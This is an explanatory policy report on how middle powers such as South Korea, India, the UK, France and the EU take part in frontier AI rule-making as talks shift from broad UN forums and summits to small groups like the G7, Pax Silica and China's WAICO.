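# How middle powers take part in frontier AI rule-making when negotiations shrink to small groups

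## What is a middle power in AI, and what is a small-group negotiation?

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence models. People almost everywhere use those models, and their governments have to deal with what goes wrong, so even countries that host none of these companies have a stake in the rules. They act on that interest by writing their own laws and by negotiating with the United States, China and one another. Since 2025, more of those negotiations have taken place in small groups whose conveners choose the participants. Some of the terms used to discuss this subject are loosely defined, "middle power" most of all.

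### Frontier models, compute and export controls

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on a description of frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is an ordinary one now. "General-purpose" refers to the range of tasks a model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI, so a general-purpose model can be far from the frontier. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as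 OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Lawmakers who want a threshold they can check tend to use compute, the processing power of the specialised chips companies use to train and run models. They usually measure training compute by the total number of arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, carries "systemic risk". Both thresholds stand in for capability, which is harder to measure.

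An export control is a law that requires a government licence before a product, software or technical knowledge goes to foreign users. It can cover AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended, as the Washington think tank Brookings recounts in *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

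That kind of cut-off is much harder with an open-weight model. Weights are the numerical parameters that store what a model has learned and determine how it behaves (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model, and neither the developer nor its government can easily withdraw it.

### Three meanings of "middle power"

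The Italian diplomat and scholar Giovanni Botero wrote in the sixteenth century of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the idea after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries at the United Nations. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) tells this history and finds that there is still no agreed definition, threshold or list of middle powers. Patrick suggests that most of the G20 apart from the United States and China could qualify in principle.

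Diplomats and scholars of international relations mix two tests for a middle power, its position (size, power, population and location) and its behaviour. Richard Higgott, with Andrew Cooper and Kim Nossal, argued that behaviour defines a middle power, above all its habit of working through institutions and seeking consensus on particular problems. Higgott (2026) now thinks that this picture of the "good international citizen" was always overstated and is now out of date. The newer middle powers hedge, siding with Washington on one issue and with Beijing on the next. Patrick keeps more of the behavioural test. He thinks an effective middle power has to be willing to lead, and other governments have to see it as independent, or "nobody's deputy sheriff", a phrase he borrows from Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister.

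According to *Rethinking middle powers as a category of practice*, one of the main uses of the term "middle power" is to let states with no real prospect of becoming great powers distinguish themselves from small ones. If so, the label is partly self-awarded, and a government's claim to it is weak evidence of influence.

Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht applies it to most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the wealth criterion because it would exclude countries whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample. They define an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over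 how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Without a frontier developer, it cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model.

A jurisdiction meets the first half of that definition if no developer headquartered there had trained a model above the Californian threshold by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates of compute. The second half has no numerical test. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on six clusters of indicators, from economic weight to participation in international AI governance, and the results range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. But they used the scores to show that the sample covers a wide range, not to set a minimum.

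The third use, "technological swing state", turns on alignment. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, applies it to states with substantial technical and political capacity that cannot impose rules on the whole system, and whose leverage comes from their room to manoeuvre between the United States and China. Tran lists several attributes, which need not all be present at once:

- a strong research base and skilled people;
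- a position in critical supply chains;
- control of infrastructure such as submarine cables or data centres;
- influence in standard-setting and negotiations.

The cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. A country could have everything on the list and still not swing between sides, because it has already committed to one. Patrick does not think that being able to tip a balance is enough to make a country a successful middle power.

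### Five hard cases

The United Kingdom hosts Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the London policy institute Chatham House calls the failure to keep the company onshore a major strategic loss. Schwab and colleagues include the UK in their sample, although it fits their headquarters test awkwardly because DeepMind runs its research from London. Including it makes sense if the test refers to the home of the parent company, which has the final say over the models. The UK still belongs at the upper edge of the category because, unlike Chile, it has a frontier laboratory's staff and offices within its jurisdiction. As a former great power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, it may not accept the label.

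France has the same kind of seat and a company, Mistral AI, that trains and releases general-purpose models. Those models are estimated to fall below California's compute threshold, so Schwab and colleagues treat France as a boundary case, along with Canada, the home of Cohere. One large enough model from Mistral would take France out of the category. The threshold is a fair test of whether a country can regulate models at their source, but a poor test of independence, because Mistral would still depend on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers, a reliance that Brookings describes as growing.

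The European Union (EU) is not a state, but in this field it often acts as one. It passes binding AI law, and neither France nor Germany has its own statute imposing duties on general-purpose models. The Bletchley Declaration lists the EU among the "countries" represented, with a note that the word includes international organisations acting within their competences. Schwab and colleagues count it as their twentieth jurisdiction. However, the EU and its members can want different things. France at first opposed EU participation in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, which the EU joined in late June 2026. "Europe's position" may therefore mean the position of the EU's institutions or that of a member state's government.

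The United Arab Emirates hosts no frontier developer, and it appears on a list of "swing states" by the analyst Cliff Kupchan that Higgott reproduces. Chatham House, however, presents it as the model of deliberate alignment. The UAE became the first international partner in Stargate, a US data-centre initiative, and gave up the aim of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI. Such a state does not swing much in Tran's sense, and it also has trouble meeting Evans's deputy-sheriff standard. Chatham House argues that Abu Dhabi bargained from strength, because it had capital and energy that the Americans wanted, and obtained substantial concessions. Both descriptions can be true, because a country's leverage may be greatest just before it chooses a side. The paper also warns that junior partners have little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities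 later shift.

India easily fits the two technological uses of "middle power". It is in the twenty-jurisdiction sample and is one of Tran's three cases. It also hedges much as Higgott describes, cooperating with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean while buying Russian oil. But its government is among those most likely to reject the term "middle power", because it sees India as a future great power.

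For questions about AI rules, a state's position matters more than how it behaves or describes itself. A middle power is a state other than the United States and China that hosts no leading frontier developer but has a market, supply-chain role, expertise or regional weight that others must take into account. A developer's host is the state where its controlling company is based, so the UK qualifies as a middle power. France and Canada qualify because their developers are not among the leading ones. The EU counts as a participant in its own right, though its members also negotiate for themselves. A country that has aligned itself with one superpower is still a middle power, and how much influence it has left is a separate question.

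### Broad forums, small groups and pairs

A broad forum is a negotiation open to all or most states, such as a UN process. A bilateral negotiation has two parties. Diplomats call a negotiation between these two sizes minilateral, a word Moisés Naím popularised in 2009. He wanted each negotiation limited to the fewest countries that could together make the most difference to a problem. He argued that talks among nearly 200 countries had been failing since the early 1990s, with missed deadlines and unpaid pledges, and that waiting for all of them to agree was futile.

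Patrick sees the appeal of small coalitions, which are nimble and which other countries can join later. He also sees a risk that they could displace permanent organisations with a legal basis, and that rival coalitions could split the world into competing orders.

The number of participants does not reliably show whether a negotiation is a small-group one. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by September 2026, more than the G20 has members, but it still counts as a small group because the United States convened it around American supply-chain interests and no state has a right to join. In a UN process, by contrast, UN membership is normally enough to take part.

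### The forms a rule can take

Negotiations over AI produce different kinds of rules, and a country that has no role in making one kind may have a large role in making another.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments state shared aims, which nobody can enforce | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 |
| Technical standard | Specialists agree on one way to build, measure or test something; use is voluntary until a law or a buyer demands it | Standards of the International Organization for Standardization |
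| National law with effects abroad | One jurisdiction sets duties that foreign firms must meet | US rules on some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology |
| Licence condition | An authority permits a transaction on terms that it can change or withdraw | US waivers for South Korean chip plants in China |
| Treaty | States that ratify the text accept legal obligations under it | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 2024 |

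South Korea's waivers show how one-sided a licence condition can be. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, Seoul negotiated exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants with American equipment without applying for a licence each time. In mid-2025, Tran notes, the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. It could do so without anyone's consent, whereas a party to a treaty can usually withdraw from it but cannot rewrite it alone.

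Standards bind countries differently, by making it harder to leave later. Tran counts adopting them among the sunk costs that make early alignment with one technological bloc difficult to reverse.

A rule's legal form is also an imperfect guide to how much force it has in practice. Japan has no binding statute that covers general-purpose AI, only guidance and strategy. Yet an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure to comply comes through procurement.

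### Four degrees of participation

"Having a seat at the table" can mean being invited, shaping the text, being able to block it, or being bound by it, and one can happen without the others.

A country may be invited too late to influence the text. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee behind the Council of Europe's AI convention as observers in 2025, after its members had adopted the text and opened it for signature. To shape a text, a country needs earlier access and usually some control of the agenda. Tran credits India with both at the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, where it shifted the discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

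A country's power to block a decision depends on the decision rule. Changes to the EU's revenue system require unanimity, so any one member can stop them. Where no such rule applies, even a superpower's objection may fail. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and pressed other governments not to sign a final declaration, but by Patrick's account the group ignored the pressure.

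A country can be bound by rules without having any of the other three. Switzerland is outside the EU, so it had no minister in the Council and no members in the Parliament that passed the AI Act, and it could not amend the law or vote on it. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument on general-purpose AI. Their expert reviewers attributed this to Switzerland's reliance, "without a membership", on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. The Act leaves the Swiss state free to legislate as it likes, but it binds Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU.

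## How did AI talks move from broad forums to small groups, and why?

Small groups wrote some of the first international texts on AI. Ministers of the G7, a club of seven advanced economies, discussed AI in 2016, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy members, adopted a recommendation on it in 2019. More countries then joined the talks over several years, first through a series of AI summits that Britain began in 2023 and later through a UN forum open to every state. But from December 2025, governments took much of the bargaining over chips, security and access to models back into small groups. The UN forum continued, so the talks were split between it and the small groups.

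### Four summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to consider what the most advanced models meant for security. The United States, China and India all supported the resulting Bletchley Declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) notes that the drafters balanced "enormous global opportunities" against a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain chose the guests, so the summit was not strictly a broad forum, but it was unusual because the United States and China endorsed the same text about the dangers of frontier AI.

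At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders and ministers issued separate declarations, and a select group of Korean and global technology companies made a voluntary promise, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The word "safety" was already gone from the summit's title. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint notes that later titles focused on "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi.

In Paris, in February 2025, the number of signatories more than doubled to over 60. China, India, Brazil and the EU were among those that endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United Kingdom, which founded the summit series, and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, refused. Natorski attributes their refusal to the words "inclusive and sustainable".

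The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026. India wanted it to be a bridge between the two superpowers and everyone else. It ended with a non-binding declaration and voluntary commitments by frontier developers to study the impact of AI. In an opinion piece, a Mint columnist describes a deadlock in which the superpowers will not restrain themselves, the companies will not slow down, and other governments sign empty statements for fear of missing out. A change in the summit's title is thin evidence that governments had stopped caring about safety. The promises are better evidence, because in a little over two years their subject went from possible catastrophe to the study of AI's effects.

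A government with something specific to negotiate had good reason to do so outside the broad forums. A text that 60 signatories could accept required very little of any of them, and the United States still declined to sign it because of two adjectives.

### The UN opens a forum to every state

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions, one promoted by the United States and the other by China, and each led to a "Group of Friends". The United States and Morocco led one group of around 70 countries, while China and Zambia led another of around 80. Natorski sees a tendency for countries to divide between the Global North and the Global South. In August 2025, though, the Assembly agreed by consensus on resolution 79/325, which set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel must present its findings at every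 Dialogue.

The Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026. The Panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

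The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. All 193 UN members had the right to attend. The United Nations' page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives nearly 170 states. The United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser speaking about adoption and economic growth.

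Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Since governments do the negotiating, this suggests that a universal forum would be unlikely to restore the Bletchley agenda.

They also disagreed about human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law, so there were middle powers on both sides. Even so, the co-chairs' September summary lists human rights, especially the protection of children, among four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest by the UN's technology office, ODET. The other three are AI's promise for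 development, the gap in capacity between countries and the need to cooperate. These areas are so broad that "convergence" may only mean that nobody objected to them.

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that the AI landscape was "very, very fragmented" and that he wanted the event to be a "Dialogue of the dialogues". The organisers gave almost the same name to the last plenary before the closing ceremony. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes a way to put the idea into practice. Coalitions of willing countries would each work on one problem, such as pooling compute or detecting deepfakes, and the UN would link their results. Costa Rica proposed a modest target for 2027, "minimum viable interoperability", which Chatham House suggests should include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident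 reports.

This plan accepts small groups and has the UN connect them. Chatham House acknowledges that the UN cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China in this way, or compete with the groups they lead. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, a digital-rights organisation, objects more broadly that the UN has no explicit authority to turn these conversations into action, and that the programme largely omitted warfare and domestic surveillance.

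The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, explains that the session's co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. South Korea thus has some control over the agenda, more than most participants in any forum have. But the Assembly has so far authorised only this one further session, while the Panel has a three-year mandate.

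### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will be based. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape global rules outside the UN system. However, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a Chinese state agency report. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

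Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The fullest list of members also includes Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa, but it deserves some caution because it comes from a technology and entertainment site, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. *Waico*, an opinion piece in Singapore's The Business Times, points out that none of the 29 countries belongs to the G7 or the EU.

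By November the number of founding members had risen to 38, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational. Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree of acceptance and may have confused the two. As of early December 2026, WAICO has a treaty, a host and members, but no rules of its own by which to judge it.

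### The small groups of 2026

Several smaller formats formed, or took up frontier AI, over the same months. Tanner and colleagues record all but the last of these:

- **December 2025:** The US State Department launches Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, with a non-binding declaration.
- **15–17 June 2026:** France hosts the G7 at Évian and invites the heads of AI companies to lunch with the leaders.
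- **25–26 June 2026:** Pax Silica admits ten new partners in Washington.
- **2 July 2026:** Rwanda's president, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launch the AI for Good Global Commission, in which about 44 heads of state, UN officials and executives sit together.
- **26 September 2026:** The United States and China announce a dialogue on AI between the two of them.

The Commission is an advisory group, not a negotiating forum, but its membership is typical of the year. It includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but leaves out most governments.

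### Arguments for fewer negotiators

Supporters of small groups can cite the Panel's figures. If two countries hold about 90% of the most powerful computing capacity, an agreement that covers both reaches most frontier training, and another hundred signatures would add little. Taken literally, this argument supports only a group of two, not a group of seven or a group of 24 without China. Supporters who want to include middle powers must also argue that the two leaders depend on other countries for parts of the supply chain, which is the premise of Pax Silica.

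Secrecy is another reason talks moved to small groups. Governments are unlikely to discuss a model's dangerous capabilities, or a break-in at a laboratory, in front of 163 delegations and the public. Since June 2026 the US government has used a classified process to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", so foreigners can discuss its details only if Washington trusts them with the information. Leaders at Évian talked about sharing incident reports, which raises the same problem.

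Private talks also have drawbacks. When members of the Council of Europe and other states negotiated their AI convention, they held the most sensitive stage in private at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public. As a result, observers could not follow the bargaining when it mattered most. The best defence of private talks is that only the evidence needs to stay secret. Governments can examine an incident in private and still publish the rule they draw from it, and any state that wants to join the finished convention can do so, but observers still cannot tell who weakened a clause or why.

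The most familiar argument for small groups is that fewer parties have to agree. Naím makes this argument for minilateral talks, and the UN's experience gives it some support. Universal membership makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes agreement on substance harder, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Iran and Russia repeatedly tried to obstruct talks on an AI ethics recommendation at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Diplomats were still amending the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, on the day they approved it.

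Still, UNESCO's members did adopt their recommendation in 2021, and small groups can fail even when they have few parties to satisfy. Canada and France led the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the EU launched in 2020 without settling its purpose. It grew to 29 members, but Natorski describes it as strained by the dominance of its two leaders, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. In 2024 it moved further into the OECD's existing work.

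### Arguments against, and the replies to them

The simplest objection to small groups is that the rules each one agrees apply only to its members. Among the largest groups of 2026, Pax Silica does not include China and WAICO does not include the United States. Each new group also adds to a crowded field, in which the Scientific Panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary.

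Defenders reply that a small group can write a rule first and let others adopt it later. Nine non-members, including Brazil and Argentina, had joined the OECD's recommendation by 2024. Chatham House expects the same of its coalitions, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example of a standard that others can build on. This works for a text, which members can share without losing anything, but less well for chips or early access to a model, because members benefit partly from others not having them.

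Legitimacy is harder to add afterwards. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was welcoming an organisation with 29 members, so he evidently did not think every limited group was illegitimate. But the small groups lack results that would make up for their limited membership, and Pax Silica's founding declaration is no more binding than the one from New Delhi. This weakens the usual argument for small groups, which is that results count more than attendance and that a universal forum protects nobody if it can agree only on what every member will accept.

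Some AI rules are also written for people who have no part in the negotiations. The UN made this complaint at the opening of its Global Dialogue in Geneva, in a press release carried by EIN Presswire, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). It argued that countries with advanced AI sectors had shaped most of the existing frameworks, while the countries most exposed to the consequences had the least say.

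Countries outside a small group are free to ignore its voluntary rules, but in practice they may have no alternative. Many have to choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, as Chatham House describes, and a buyer in that position has to accept the seller's terms. A better approach is to invite some of the affected states, as France did at Évian with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. They took part throughout the discussions, but as guests, and the G7 leaders adopted the declarations.

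The need for secrecy is the strongest of these arguments for a small group, but also the narrowest. It justifies discussing incidents and dangerous capabilities in closed meetings, but not using those meetings to decide who may buy chips or what duties developers owe to users in countries that had no part in the talks.

### Do small groups open up over time?

Most of these objections are weaker if closed groups usually admit outsiders later, and Natorski's study is the main evidence that they do. He classified AI frameworks by whether they were new or built on an existing organisation, and by whether outsiders could join. He drew on public documents, a few anonymous interviews and his own attendance at UN meetings and summits on military AI, up to mid-2025.

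He found that restricted groups led by middle powers tended to begin with like-minded countries and then open to non-Western states, including China. He names Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, the Netherlands and France as the leaders. One of his cases is the summits on military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first and South Korea the second, and about 80 countries sent delegations. Regional bodies such as the EU and the African Union stayed closed because their membership depends on geography.

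Small groups have opened to more states, but it is not clear that middle powers caused this. A US-led declaration on military AI also grew, from 47 states in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. So did the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Its Friends Group grew to include 54 states and the EU. But opening a process to more states can mean little. The G7 adopted the principles in 2023 and launched the Friends Group in 2024, so most of the group's members were supporting a text that others had finished.

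The groups of 2026 fit half of the pattern, in that they add members. Pax Silica went from 14 signatories to 24 in June, and WAICO from 29 to 38 by November. But a superpower leads each group, and new members join an arrangement built around its interests. The US-China dialogue is closed to third parties. France came closest to the older model by inviting guests to the G7 summit at Évian. Yet the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's most open AI initiative, although officials had updated its reporting framework only weeks before.

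For now, however, countries can take part in rival groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil was France's guest at Évian a month before it became a WAICO founder. Taking part in both may matter more to a country than how open either group is.

### What regional bodies were doing meanwhile

Countries outside the main small groups were also writing AI policy together. In *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), University of Cambridge researchers examined 327 documents published between 2015 and 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20. They used a language model for a first round of coding by theme, then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and mapped the links between them.

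All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including skills, work, gender equality and climate, but they differed in method. In their documents, for example, APEC favours reducing bias in algorithms through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, while the African Union calls for data that represents African cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this use of different tools for the same purpose "functional equivalence". They conclude that countries can make their rules work together without adopting a single model, and that a forum gains power by convening the debate even when it does not own the technology. ASEAN is their example of a body that works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that none of them dominates.

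Some of their claims go further than the evidence. They write that a "global majority" with 62% of world GDP is rejecting the choice between Washington and Beijing, but 62% is the share held by APEC, which includes both the United States and China. The sample also includes press releases, which record what officials wanted to announce, not what governments then did. Themes as broad as "digital transformation" would probably appear in almost any economic forum's papers.

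The study shows that these bodies had their own working agenda, which was close to what governments asked for in Geneva, where their first priority was capacity-building. The agenda was mostly about using AI, and the ten themes do not include chips, export controls or the testing of frontier models.

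## Who is admitted to the small groups, and what is a seat worth?

Governments discuss chips, export controls and frontier models mainly in the small groups, so a country that wants a say in those subjects must first join one. The G7 has a fixed membership, and the country hosting each year's summit picks the guests. The United States invites countries into Pax Silica, mostly for what they can add to the supply chain for chips and minerals. The United States and China talk to each other because their companies train the frontier models.

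| | G7 | Pax Silica | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on admission | The members; the year's host picks the guests | The United States | The two governments |
| Stated criterion | Commitment to open democracy and individual liberty | An allied or trusted country with a strategic asset, such as chips, minerals or energy | None |
| Apparent criterion | A place held since the 1970s; for guests, usefulness to the host's agenda | A useful asset, plus political alignment with Washington | Frontier developers and most of the world's top computing power |
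| Members | Seven states and the EU | 24 or 25 signatories, including the EU | Two |
| Rights of members | To agree to each text or hold it up; guests may endorse a text | To sign or decline each document; no published voting rule | To refuse any outcome |

### What a G7 guest can do

The G7 has no application procedure, so a country such as South Korea depends on the host for an invitation. At Évian in June 2026, the French president invited the leaders of South Korea, India, Brazil, Egypt, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (2026), by John Kirton of the G7 Research Group, reports that the summit issued nine documents and that all nine G7 leaders (seven heads of state or government and the two EU presidents) agreed to every one.

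Guests could endorse the documents individually. South Korea endorsed seven of them, Egypt four, and India and Brazil three each. Only the statement on geopolitical issues had no outside supporters. Australia endorsed the declaration on critical minerals without attending the summit, so a country that has something the members need can join a text without being there.

The right to endorse a text gives a guest little influence. A guest that dislikes the text can leave its name off, but the members can publish anyway, and the next host may not invite that guest again. There was also little AI policy to endorse. Kirton counts 172 commitments in the nine documents, ten of them on children's safety online and few on AI itself. The members still make the decisions, although guests may now matter more in the discussions. Kirton reports another analyst's view that the G7 is becoming "less an exclusive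 club than an important convening power", because it needs guests such as the Emirates and the heads of technology companies.

### How Pax Silica grew

Officials from seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the full text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories encourage partnerships at every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals refining and energy to "frontier foundation models". They also agree to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing their own rules to protect sensitive technology.

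For a country without a frontier developer, the most important line in the declaration is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The word "endeavor" doesn't commit them to providing it, and the text leaves open whether a trusted partner is a state or a company. The same question arises in the later US plan to give "trusted partners" access to frontier models. The declaration has no rules on admission, voting or withdrawal.

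Countries attended the Pax Silica meeting because Washington invited them. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), recorded that a senior civil servant attended "at the invitation of the United States of America". The Netherlands and the UAE also attended but did not sign, according to the South Korean broadcaster KBS World's *Pax Silica*. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests.

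Qatar became the eighth signatory of the Pax Silica declaration on 12 January 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk reported, and the UAE signed the same month. India joined in February on the sidelines of the New Delhi AI summit (The Tribune, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). Finland, Norway, Sweden and the Philippines had also joined by late June. The largest intake came around the Washington summit of 25 and 26 June. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed two days before it opened, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to follow that week.

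There seems to be no agreed count of Pax Silica's signatories. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports 22 after the June intake. The Financial Times expected 24, according to XYZ's Polish report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The Washington think tank ITIF found 25 by August in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

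Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, explained in ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) that he wanted something more agile than the G7 or the G20. He told the Financial Times that no existing group was built to manage the AI economy, XYZ reports. He also presented it as part of an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. In his view, the Compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" can be read as encouraging countries to pay for inefficient copies of what others already have.

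### Is a role in the supply chain enough?

The State Department describes Pax Silica as a group of allied and trusted partners organised around strategic assets: computing power, silicon, critical minerals and energy. A role in the supply chain helps a country get invited, but politics determines the terms on which it takes part. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, yet the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* lists Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant", probably because of its disputed diplomatic status. Qatar, which has gas and capital but no comparable chip industry, joined within a month.

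Some countries also have the assets but hesitate or choose to stay out. The Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, took six months to sign. France, the sharpest critic in the EU, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and thought it contradicted the EU's aim of depending less on foreign technology. The European Commission answered that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) relays both positions from Euronews, but it was published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute. Canada attended the founding as a guest but six months later was still missing from the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

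The signatories' rank fits the Commission's reading. Roberto Viola, a director-general, signed for the EU, and Germany sent its ambassador in Washington. Governments usually have more senior people sign commitments they consider important.

In June the State Department also collected signatures for a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had joined by August. It is closer to AI rule-making than anything else Pax Silica has produced. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The commitment is political, but it still constrains signatories, because a government that signs and later drafts strict requirements for American developers can expect Washington to bring up its signature.

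### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration in full, with the State Department's introduction.

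After a long preamble, the signatories set out a common understanding of two things they want to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. The test is harm. A technology counts if its theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories, or if its misuse could pose a significant risk to their security.
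- **Critical infrastructure** covers the physical and digital systems those supply chains run on, such as ports, communications, energy and logistics platforms. Here the test is whether disruption, hostile control or a leak of data would cause significant harm.

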